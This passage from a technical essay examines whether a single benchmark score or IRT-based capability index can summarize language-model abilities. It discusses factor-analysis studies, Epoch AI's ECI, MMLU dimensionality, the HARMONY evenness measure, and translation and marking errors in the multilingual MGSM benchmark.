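Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the parameter values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

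They write that the assumption of a single capability is "of course not the case" but defend it by its results. One check compares the capability estimates with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while scores on a single benchmark account for a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Six of the 18 did better than the combined estimate, but each had data on 13 models or fewer. The formula also predicts benchmark scores fairly well, with exceptions that look like specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

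The method still has the weighting problem. Its inputs are average scores, because many benchmarks' item-level results are unavailable, and Ho and colleagues warn that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would in effect double its weight. Suppose a model scores 73% on a coding benchmark and 27% on a mathematics benchmark with the same difficulty and a slope of 1. Ignoring the penalty, the best fit predicts 50% on both, so the model's capability equals the benchmarks' difficulty. If someone splits the coding benchmark in two and the model scores 73% on each half, the best fit predicts 58%, and the estimated capability rises by 0.31 units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the split would raise the estimate by the equivalent of more than half a year of progress.

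The ECI began with this method and now uses a Bayesian version. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit gives a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and the index is the mean of that range, published with a 90% interval. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model needs only about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

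Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports an index for 264 models, using each model's best score on each benchmark. FrontierMath counts as two benchmarks, one for its easier tiers and one for its hardest. The split reflects a difference in difficulty, but a model with scores on both still has two FrontierMath results in the fit.

On this scale, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A faster rise in the index could therefore come mostly from some kinds of task.

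### How much one factor explains

Factor analysis measures more directly how well one number per model can summarize benchmark results. For example, a single factor might explain 75% of the variance in standardized scores.

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together they explained 82% of the variance, and no single factor explained more than 33%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews the study, notes that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Because the three factors are correlated, there could be a general factor above them, so the result conflicts less with later work than it seems to.

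Later studies mostly find one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. A two-factor solution was unstable, and its factors correlated at 0.78. Their preferred model still needed a weaker second factor for some tests. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explains 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports the same share for 156 models on 10 common benchmarks, but treats it partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. If so, these studies agree partly because of which tests people chose.

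The extremes are further apart. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds that one component explains 90% of the variance over 19 models and five benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the figure is about half. The number of benchmarks affects these shares, but not by enough to explain the difference. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

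(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

A share of 90% with five benchmarks implies a correlation of about 0.88, while 50% with twenty benchmarks implies about 0.47. Epoch AI used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards, including several in which a model operates a computer or writes software over many steps. These newer tasks may have less in common. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from similar models, so its figure is not exact either.

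Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant, but it was easy to interpret. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it, being good at agentic tasks (those that take many steps with software tools) and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI offers two possible reasons for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent one. If the world is deep, a high overall score is a good reason to expect competence on subgroups that the benchmarks leave out, whereas in a contingent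 world that competence depends on whether the developer worked on them.

Krakauer looks for specialization by removing the first component and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten correlations are then negative, and the mean is −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialized abilities hidden under the general one, but removing the component would produce most of the negative correlation anyway. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so a model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The two clearly positive correlations are better evidence of specialization. One is between two benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science, and the other is between a benchmark of simpler arithmetic and one of coding.

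### Why a short test can recover a long one

If models differ mainly along one dimension, a few well-chosen items should be enough to rank them. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested this on six safety benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark and then chose items adaptively, so that each answer determined the next item. The rule is to pick the item with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer narrows down the ability estimate:

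I = a²P(1 − P)

Here a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's estimated chance of responding safely. With a = 2 and P = 0.5, the information is 1. If P rises to 0.95, the response is nearly certain in advance and the information falls to 0.19. An item with a = 0.5 and P = 0.5 gives 0.06, so sixteen such items would match the first.

On AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts, six prompts chosen adaptively for each model ranked ten held-out models almost the same way as the full benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Six random prompts gave a correlation of 0.73. On HarmBench, however, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 items, adaptive selection had reached a correlation of only 0.82 after 3,000 items, compared with 0.97 for random selection. Spagliardi and colleagues add that the item parameters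 hold only for the population of models they tested, and that safety may not be a single trait.

This saves a lot of work for anyone who wants the ranking. But the test uses the full benchmark's average as its standard, so it can't show whether that average describes each kind of request. AIR-Bench has 314 categories of risk, and six prompts can cover at most six of them. A model that is unsafe in one of the other 308 could keep its place in both rankings.

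Random samples show this more clearly, because they recover an average whatever the items measure. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts reached 0.93, against 0.94 for 38 chosen ones. In the benchmark of 900 history and 100 chemistry items, model B scored 89% overall and 35% in chemistry. A random sample of 20 items gives an unbiased estimate of the 89%, but it contains only two chemistry items on average, and about one such sample in eight contains none. Choosing items for how well they separate strong models from weak ones could make this worse. An item that exposes an unusual weakness in a few otherwise strong models will tend to do poorly on that criterion, so the selection rule will pass over it.

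Comparing scores with an outside measure, such as human preferences, is more informative than checking their agreement with the full test. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted a single ability to the results of 12 models on 11 benchmarks, and found that items selected with their method gave rankings closer to human preferences. This supports the single score as a guide to which model people will like overall, but it doesn't test whether one ability is enough, which Zhou and colleagues assume.

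### High correlations and uneven models

The correlations at the start of this argument describe how models line up across benchmarks. They put surprisingly loose limits on how uneven one model can be. Here are invented scores for three weak models and three strong ones:

| Model | History | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Weak 1 | 10% | 30% |
| Weak 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Weak 3 | 30% | 10% |
| Strong 1 | 70% | 90% |
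| Strong 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Strong 3 | 90% | 70% |

Across all six models, the correlation between history and chemistry scores is 0.86, and one component explains 93% of the variance. Yet four of the six models have a 20-point gap between the two subjects. Among the three strong models, the correlation is −1, so the best at history is the worst at chemistry. All three average 80%, so a buyer can't use the average to choose between them.

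Pooling the two groups creates the high correlation. In the simplest case, where both subjects have the same spread, the pooled correlation is

r = (B + ρW) / (B + W)

B is the variance between the groups' averages, W is the variance within groups, and ρ is the correlation within groups. In the table, B is 900, W is about 67 and ρ is −1, which gives an overall correlation of 0.86. The further apart the weak and strong models are, the larger B becomes and the less ρ matters. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. Its results on one benchmark range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test.

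Krakauer's data allow a rough check, because they can be divided by release date. These are the first component's shares on four benchmarks:

| Models | Number | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 93% |
| All, after removing the time trend | 22 | 81% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

With only four models, four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of about 60% by chance, so we can conclude little from the fall to 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The 81% is more useful, and it supports a general factor, since most of the common variation remains when release dates no longer contribute to it. But removing the time trend doesn't remove all of the pooling, because models of about the same age can differ greatly in strength. Llama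 2 70B Chat came out four months after GPT-4 and scored lowest on Krakauer's five-benchmark general factor, while GPT-4 was 58% of the way from there to the top score.

Even a correlation that owes nothing to pooling leaves room for large gaps. Suppose scores in two subjects each have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and correlate at 0.73, the median that Epoch AI found for ranks. The gap between a model's two scores then has a standard deviation of

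20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.73)) = 14.7 points

If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about one model in 20 has a gap more than 29 points from the average. With a correlation of 0.95, the figure is still 12 points. The size of the average gap also doesn't affect the correlation. If every model scored 40 points lower in chemistry than in history, the correlation would be exactly 1.

When models are several years apart, gaps of this size rarely change which one is judged stronger, and one score is a sensible way to follow the frontier. The gaps matter more between models of similar overall strength. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude score higher on the software index than on the general one. Earlier Claude models scored clearly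 lower in mathematics than on the general index, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of their general scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cybersecurity index with 34 additional benchmarks, added because the general pool contains almost none on the subject. The general index therefore reflects a model's hacking ability only to the extent that it rises and falls with the model's other abilities.

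## The case that one score merges several abilities

Critics of single scores think a benchmark average combines abilities that are too loosely linked for strength in one to reliably indicate strength in another. They want evaluators to report a subgroup profile, which lists a model's score on each subgroup of inputs. Few of them would drop the average. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* keeps it for tracking overall progress and adds profiles for choosing between models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues want HARMONY, their measure of evenness, reported alongside the average. Paquin and Jain recommend separate indices for recalling facts and for reasoning.

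Paquin and Jain also make the boldest claim. They write in their abstract that MMLU "conflates fundamentally separable constructs" and mainly measures recall, but their detailed results support a weaker claim.

### What makes MMLU items hard

Paquin and Jain fitted the two-parameter IRT formula to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU items. The difficulty estimates are very stable, with a correlation of 0.992 between two random halves of the models. They used MMLU's existing division into 19 STEM subjects, with 3,153 items, and 38 other subjects, which kept them from choosing a convenient split after seeing the results. They acknowledge that this division is only a rough stand-in for reasoning versus recall. College biology, a STEM subject, needs a lot of memory, while formal logic, which counts as non-STEM, needs chains of inference.

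A regression predicts each question's difficulty from nine features of its wording. Two of them estimate how much reasoning the question needs. To compute these, a program links words that signal a logical step, such as conditionals, into a graph, then measures the longest path and counts the nodes. The other seven cover sentence structure, the share of words that are named entities, the rarity and concreteness of the vocabulary, the nesting of meanings, and negation.

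The features explain 3.57% of the variance in difficulty across all items, partly because it is hard to predict an item's difficulty from its wording. On items held back from the fit, the features explain 3.3%, a neural network that reads the whole question and its answer options explains 12.7%, and the name of the subject alone explains 13.5%. The features explain more within STEM (7.3%) than outside it (3.6%), but random groups of 19 subjects produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08).

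The main test is whether the same features make items hard in both groups. The regression for this is

difficulty = β₀ + Σ βₖxₖ + γs + Σ δₖ(xₖ × s) + error

where the x's are the nine features and s is 1 for a STEM item and 0 for any other. If all nine δ's are zero, the features work the same way in both groups. A joint statistic for the nine δ's comes to 138 if every item counts as independent, and the p-value is then about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. But items in the same subject share sources, authors and style, so the effective sample is closer to 57 subjects than to 14,042 items. Allowing for this reduces the statistic to 28.2. The usual chi-square table still gives p = 0.0009, but that table is unreliable with so few subjects. Paquin and Jain therefore simulated the statistic under the assumption of no difference. The 5% cut-off rose from 16.9 to 34.7, and the p-value became 0.060.

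The joint test narrowly misses the conventional threshold, but one feature, the share of named entities, passes on its own after correction for nine tests (p = 0.014). In STEM, an item whose share is one standard deviation higher is 0.14 standard deviations harder, while outside STEM there is no relation. Paquin and Jain think entities are constraints to keep track of in STEM questions and memory cues elsewhere. The feature may instead mark calculation questions, since spaCy, the software they used, usually counts numbers and quantities as entities. The longest reasoning path has almost the same slope in both groups, 0.060 in STEM and 0.062 outside it, which fits poorly with the idea that the groups differ in how much they depend on reasoning.

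Even a decisive result here would not show that MMLU measures two abilities. If long sentences made physics items harder but had no effect on history items, the regression would find different slopes. A single ability could still determine every model's chances of answering each item correctly, because IRT lets items have any difficulty for any reason. The number of abilities depends on how models rank against one another on different items, which the regression doesn't measure.

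### A correlation of 0.965

Paquin and Jain test the number of abilities separately. They give each model a STEM ability and a non-STEM ability, let each item depend only on the ability for its group, and estimate the correlation between the two. If MMLU measured a single ability, the correlation would be 1. The estimate is 0.965, and under the fitted model there is essentially no chance that the correlation is above 0.99. A second calculation, without IRT, takes 1,576 items from each group, correlates the models' scores on the two sets, and divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to correct for random error. The result is 0.977, with a range of 0.974 to 0.980 over 200 random splits.

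They also hid 5% of the answers, about 704,000, and predicted them from the rest. The two-ability model did better by a total of 243.6 nats, a unit of log-probability, which is far too much to be luck (z = 8.2). But the gain averages 0.00035 nats per hidden answer. Where the one-ability model gave the observed answer a 70% chance, the two-ability model would typically give it about 70.02%.

The second ability is detectable with 14 million responses but adds very little for most models. For 83.5% of them, the two abilities are within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and Paquin and Jain accept that the aggregate score adequately describes the general population of models. The exceptions tend to be models they describe as tuned for reasoning. Qwen2-72B's STEM ability is 0.88 standard deviations above its non-STEM ability. A buyer with technical work would most want to find these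 exceptions, so reporting both abilities could be worthwhile even if the second is redundant for most models.

The correlation of 0.965 may also overstate how closely the abilities agree among similar models. The sample runs from 3.2 million parameters to over 180 billion, and pooling weak and strong models raises the correlation. As an illustration, if nine tenths of the variance in ability lies between levels of strength, the pooling formula gives 0.965 = 0.9 + 0.1ρ, where ρ is the correlation among models at one level. That correlation would be only 0.65. The true share of variance between levels could be higher or lower than nine tenths.

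*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in benchmark results is largely a proxy for model size. It proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities determine the scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, this statistical model had no dominant factor and fit better than ordinary factor models on measures that penalize complexity. That is a good reason to expect distinct abilities among models of the same size. The general factor still reflects a real difference, since larger models are better at most tasks and a buyer can choose a larger one.

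The 1,000 entries in the MMLU study include only 869 distinct sets of parameters and 50 combinations of base family and size. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, which uses 4,272 models from the same leaderboard, classes about 98% of them as community variants, mostly of a few base models. These variants probably inherit much of their ability profile from their base models. The 1,000 entries may therefore provide only about 50 independent cases of how STEM and other abilities go together, with few chances to see whether one varies without the other.

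### Who stays in the top 50

Even a correlation close to 1 can allow serious mistakes in choosing a model. Of the 50 models with the best overall MMLU scores, 46 are also in the top 50 on non-STEM items, but only 39 are in the top 50 on STEM items. A buyer who used the overall score to pick the 50 best STEM models would therefore get 11 wrong, or 22%. Paquin and Jain present this figure in their abstract as a practical consequence of merging two constructs.

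Paquin and Jain's controls make it hard to maintain that the 22% displacement under STEM reflects a separate ability. STEM has fewer items than the overall score, so its ranking is noisier. Random sets with the same number of items displace 14.4% of the top 50 on average, and 22% is not clearly higher (p = 0.086). Matched random sets of whole subjects displace 22.4%, slightly more than STEM does (p = 0.61), so a buyer who switched from the overall score to an arbitrary group of subjects would see about as much of the top 50 change. In the body of the paper, Paquin and Jain say they treat the 22% as a loss to practitioners, not as independent evidence for separate constructs.

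However, the control that uses whole subjects displaces more models than the one that uses the same number of scattered items, so items within a subject seem to share something that makes models rank a little differently on them than on the rest of the test. This supports reporting scores by subject more than dividing the test into STEM and everything else. Small changes in rank still mean little, because even seven pairs of duplicate models, whose overall accuracies agree within 0.1%, differ by a median of 3 places on STEM and by as many as 23.

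### How HARMONY measures evenness

MMLU is easy to divide by subject because its questions are labeled, but many benchmarks have no such labels. The HARMONY method therefore finds subgroups first and then measures how evenly a model performs across them.

The method first groups the items into clusters. For each pair of items, it compares the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens while producing the answer, and converts the difference into a similarity between 0 and 1. An algorithm called spectral clustering then groups items that are highly similar to each other. The method tries every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters. Because the similarities depend on the model's probabilities, each model has its own clusters.

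The next step gives every cluster a closeness score with a bell-shaped function, or kernel:

Kᵢ = exp(−((pᵢ − μ) / h)²)

Here pᵢ is the model's accuracy in cluster i and μ is its overall accuracy. K is 1 when the two are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The bandwidth h sets how fast K falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the cluster accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02.

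The closeness scores are then weighted by cluster size and rescaled to add up to 1, which gives the performance masses:

mᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY is the entropy of these masses, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its largest possible value for k clusters:

HARMONY = −Σ mᵢ ln mᵢ / ln k

It is 1 when all the masses are equal and 0 when one cluster has all the mass. Here are four invented models, each with four subgroups of equal size:

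| Accuracy in each subgroup (%) | Mean | h | Masses | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 40 | 70 | 0.020 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 80, 80, 80, 70 | 77.5 | 0.020 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | 0.297 | 0.14, 0.36, 0.36, 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 66, 62, 58, 54 | 60 | 0.059 | 0.14, 0.36, 0.36, 0.14 | 0.93 |

In the first row, three of the four subgroups are at the median accuracy of 80%, so the median distance is zero and h takes its minimum of 0.02. The subgroups at 80% are 0.10 above the mean, or five bandwidths, so K is e⁻²⁵ for each. The subgroup at 40% is fifteen bandwidths below the mean, so its K is e⁻²²⁵. Because e⁻²⁵ is e²⁰⁰ times larger, the three subgroups at 80% share practically all the mass, and HARMONY is ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79. If the weak subgroup were at 70% instead of 40%, it would still get almost no mass, and HARMONY would still be about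 0.79.

In the third row, the median distance is 0.20, so the bandwidth h is 0.297 and even the subgroups at 90% and 30% keep some mass. In the fourth row, the gaps and the bandwidth are both one fifth as large, so every K is the same and HARMONY is again 0.93.

HARMONY measures whether some subgroups stand apart from the others, relative to the model's usual spread, but not how large the gaps are. It rates subgroup scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 as more even than 80, 80, 80 and 70, although the worst subgroup in the first set scores 40 points lower. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose this deliberately, noting that the variance of subgroup scores would measure the size of the gaps but has no natural scale from 0 to 1. That seems a poor choice for anyone worried about a model's worst subgroup, and the list of subgroup scores is more useful to them.

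Cluster sizes also affect HARMONY. In the history and chemistry example, Model A scored 85% on both subjects, so its average describes each one exactly. But if the two clusters are 900 history items and 100 chemistry items, its masses are 0.9 and 0.1 and its HARMONY is only 0.47. Model B, which scored 95% and 35%, gets 0.17. HARMONY ranks the two models correctly, but a value of 0.47 alone could result from uneven performance or from uneven cluster sizes. HARMONY doesn't correct for item difficulty either.

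### HARMONY on real benchmarks

Across 19 benchmarks and 36 models, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that HARMONY tends to vary less between models on benchmarks where its average is higher (r = −0.785 between the mean and the variance). A few benchmarks therefore look even for nearly every model, while others look uneven for only some. Model size has no consistent effect: larger Gemma and OLMo models are more even than smaller ones, but larger Qwen and Llama models are less even. In two OLMo models followed through training, HARMONY dipped early and then rose steadily. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it would not have revealed this shift.

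The paper illustrates these numbers with two MMLU subjects. Five Qwen3 models average 0.85 in college biology and 0.75 in college physics. In biology, with one exception, a model with a higher overall score also scores at least as high in all three clusters. In physics, the models' order changes more across clusters. The 4-billion-parameter model trails the 14-billion one overall, 58.8% to 69.6%, but leads it on electromagnetism, 83.3% to 66.7%. That lead amounts to a single question, because the cluster has only about six items.

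Clustering by a model's own predictions could exaggerate unevenness, because it might group items that the model gets wrong in the same way, whatever their topic. To check this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues clustered the items by the meaning of their text, using the same clusters for every model. The new HARMONY values correlate at 0.90 with the original ones and differ from them by 0.11 on average. The two methods broadly agree on which benchmarks are uneven, but a difference of 0.11 is enough to make small differences between models meaningless.

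The rebalancing experiment removed items that closely resembled others. The formula removed more items from benchmarks with low HARMONY, about 24% at a score of 0.5 compared with about 7% at 0.9. HARMONY usually rose, and significant shifts in overall accuracy were more common on the benchmarks where it had been low. Heavier pruning alone could explain this, so a second version of the experiment removed the same share of items from every benchmark, at levels from 10% to 50%. The pattern was the same.

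Some of this follows from arithmetic, since new weights can't change the average if accuracy is the same in every subgroup. The experiment still shows that for some benchmarks the headline score depends noticeably on how many near-duplicates the builders happened to collect. It can't show that the rebalanced score is correct, because that depends on what the user wants the test to represent.

### Pairs of models that change places

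A user who knows what the test should represent can build it from existing items. BenchHub, the system behind *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, contains 839,000 items in ten languages, and a language model labels the items. Its subject labels are right about 87% of the time on a validation set. Benchmark names are a poor guide to content. About 65% of the English items fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects, including questions about historical basketball rosters in a benchmark for tool use.

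The 15 models form 105 pairs, and about 31 of those pairs (29.5%) swap order between "science" and "art and sports". The median model moves five places between its best and worst subject, and three places between its best and worst skill. These figures are more direct evidence about the number of abilities than HARMONY is, because under the IRT formulas with a single ability, only chance can reverse a pair.

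It is unclear how many of the 31 reversals are due to chance, and mislabelled items blur the categories. The pairs are also not independent, because a single model that is unusually good at science can swap places with up to 14 others. Three such models could account for all 31 reversals. The result is good evidence that the choice of subject can affect which model a buyer picks, but weaker evidence of a general split between scientific and cultural ability.

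Someone choosing a model may not need to know why the rankings differ between tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* assembled a test for an English legal chatbot from law items that need reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B came first and Qwen3-Next-80B second, the reverse of their order on a general mix of subjects, and Gemma 3 12B entered the top five. In a similar test for a guide to traditional Korean art, only the models in third and fifth place changed among the top five. Someone building the legal chatbot can use its ranking without deciding whether legal reasoning is a separate ability, provided that the test has enough items and they resemble the real work.

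### A second ability or a difference in items

Models can rank differently across subgroups because the subgroups require different abilities, or because the items in one subgroup are worse at measuring the same ability. The cause matters to anyone who wants to predict performance on items outside the test.

Item quality varies greatly across MMLU subjects. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a separate one-ability model to each subject, using 6,544 model entries. An item has zero discrimination if better models are no more likely to get it right. This was true of 58 of the 100 items in college mathematics, 46 of 100 in abstract algebra and 121 of 270 in high school mathematics, but only 5 of 193 in high school government and politics.

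Poor items lower the correlation between two tests even if both measure the same ability. If a politics test has a reliability of 0.95 and an algebra test has a reliability of 0.55, models' scores on the two can correlate at no more than √(0.95 × 0.55), or 0.72. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.72 would correct for this and restore the true correlation of 1. The correlations between subjects in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* come from raw scores, so low reliability may partly explain why they go as low as 0.489, against a median of 0.916. The 0.977 that Paquin and Jain report already includes a correction of this kind, so random error is unlikely to explain it.

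Differences in difficulty are harder to correct. Here are the expected scores of five models with a single ability on an easy test and a hard one. All items have a discrimination of 2 and a guessing parameter of 0.25, and the difficulties are −1 and 2:

| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 63% | 25% |
| 0 | 91% | 26% |
| 1 | 99% | 34% |
| 2 | 100% | 63% |
| 3 | 100% | 91% |

The correlation between the columns is only 0.58, even though the scores contain no random error. The weaker models differ only on the easy test, because they are close to guessing on the hard one, and the stronger models differ only on the hard test. Correcting for reliability does not change the correlation. The rank correlation is not affected, because the models are in the same order in both columns.

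MMLU's mathematics items are hard for many of the models on the leaderboard, and Paquin and Jain's two-ability model seems to have no guessing parameter. Some of the gap between 0.965 and 1 could therefore come from the shape of the curves. A more convincing comparison would test whether the two-ability model predicts hidden answers better than a one-ability model with guessing and flexible curves.

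Guessing had a large effect on another result in the same study. Among STEM items, Paquin and Jain found that stronger models seemed to lose much more from extra reasoning depth, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity to depth. But data simulated with a guessing floor and no such effect gave a correlation of −0.90. When they built guessing into the formula, one standard deviation of extra depth lowered the log-odds by 0.300 for a model of average ability and by 0.386 for a model one unit higher in ability. That formula multiplies ability by a − 0.086W, where a is the item's discrimination and W is its depth. The larger loss for stronger models is therefore equivalent to deep items separating models slightly less well, and explaining it doesn't require a second ability.

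If a test measures a second ability, models that do better than the first ability predicts on one item that needs the second should also do so on other items that need it. Bad items that only add noise do not produce this pattern. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, looked for the pattern in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in eight domains, using 29 models and 428 items. To learn what chance would produce, they simulated models with a single ability answering items with the same estimated difficulties and discriminations as the real ones.

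The leftover correlations were almost identical within and between domains, well inside the range expected from a single ability. Domain labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of responses, compared with an average of 3.1% in the simulations. If the domains had separate abilities correlated at 0.8, this figure would have exceeded its cut-off about 79% of the time, which makes clearly distinct abilities unlikely. At a correlation of 0.9, the test detected separate abilities only about a third of the time, and it would usually miss a difference as small as the one in MMLU.

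One of their four measures gave a different result. The median rank correlation between domains was 0.43, while the simulations averaged 0.68 and only 0.6% of them gave a value that low. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the domains don't behave as separate abilities, but that rankings shift between them more than a single ability would produce. Weak domain-specific skills would explain this, but the simulation might also explain it, because it drew abilities from a normal distribution. If most of the real models are closer in ability than that distribution implies, they will swap places more often by chance.

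Factor analysis alone can't settle whether one score merges several abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor, and every benchmark's loading on it was above 0.76. A loading of 0.76 leaves 1 − 0.76², or 42%, of a benchmark's variance unexplained. That remainder could be noise or a real skill that no other benchmark in the set requires, and one set of scores isn't enough to tell which.

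If the ranking of two models reverses in chemistry, an evaluator can check whether luck caused it by testing both on new chemistry items of similar difficulty. A reversal due to luck will tend to disappear, while one that persists on well-made items is hard to reconcile with a single ability. Evidence can also come from training. If developers train a model specifically on mathematics and its mathematics score rises much more than its other scores, relative to models of similar strength, the difference probably comes from the model rather than the test items. The reasoning-tuned models in the MMLU study are a loose example, because their tuning fits the direction of the gap.

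*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* offers a compromise for reporting while the question is open. It estimates a model's ability in each of 56 MMLU subjects and its overall ability, then pulls the subject estimates towards the overall one. All subjects count equally in defining the overall ability, although they range from 91 to 1,534 items. Pulling the estimates together adds the most precision in the smallest subjects, where a model's answers provide the least information about its ability. For the same reason, the method will tend to understate a true specialist's strength in a small subject.

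## The case for finding and replacing biased items

Some of the unevenness in benchmark results may come from the test. If a model scores lower in French than in English, the cause could be a few mistranslated problems or a marking program that misreads French numbers. Evaluators who take this view want to find the items that work differently across languages or model families, and correct or drop them before concluding that the models are uneven.

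### Repairing a translated test

The best evidence for fixing biased items comes from MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), a set of 250 arithmetic word problems in English and ten translations. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, ran 11 models on the original version. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French. The French score was odd because GPT-5 solved 95.2% in Swahili, which has far less training text. All 11 models did worse in French than in English.

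Part of the gap came from the marking program. It treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read "2.000", a French way of writing two thousand, as 2. With a better program, GPT-5's French score rose to 90.0%, and correcting the questions raised it to 98.4%. The English score also rose, to 99.6%, because some of the English questions were ambiguous. The gap between the languages fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250, without any change to the model. The marking program had an even larger effect on Gemma 3 27B in Bengali. The model often answered in Bengali numerals, and its score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% once the program could read them.

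Many of the translation errors were small. In one problem, "every second glass" was cheaper in the English, but each additional glass was cheaper in the German. In another German problem, the question was how many girls were in the Girl Scouts instead of how many were not. A third had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended meaning and answered correctly.

To find the errors, Peter and colleagues looked for translated questions that most strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate each one again, checked that the facts were the same, and tested the models on the new version. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or, for 22 questions, reworded the English original. This procedure has a weakness. It stops when the models succeed, so a faithful translation that models find hard in Telugu would also be redone and might come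 out easier. The errors they document are real, though, and the marking fix, which doesn't depend on this procedure, closed more than half of GPT-5's French gap by itself.

The corrections did not remove every gap. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller model, scored 22.0 points lower in Swahili than in English before the corrections and 18.4 points lower after. Peter and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have limited ability to reason across languages. They also warn that the strongest models now solve nearly every MGSM problem in every language, so a harder test might still show differences between languages.

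### Items that shift between languages

Peter and colleagues needed models that could already solve almost all of the problems. A statistical search for DIF doesn't require such models, so it can also cover harder benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues ran 102 models on MGSM and 103 on Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, using 400 questions in each of seven languages. They fitted the IRT formulas separately in each language and compared the results.

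Difficulty rankings agreed best across languages. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Under the three-parameter formula on MGSM, it was 0.52 for difficulty, 0.41 for guessing and 0.18 for discrimination. One likely reason is that difficulty depends mostly on how many models pass an item, and a long calculation stays long when translated. Discrimination depends on which models pass, which is more sensitive to wording and to how well each model knows the language. Dhar and colleagues likewise attribute the low agreement to language-specific features of the wording.

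Discrimination estimates from different languages correlated at 0.10 on average, and estimation error explains little of this disagreement. Within one language, estimates from two separate halves of the set of models correlated at 0.61 on average. That implies a reliability of about 0.76 with all the models, so estimates for two languages with identical true discriminations should also correlate at about 0.76.

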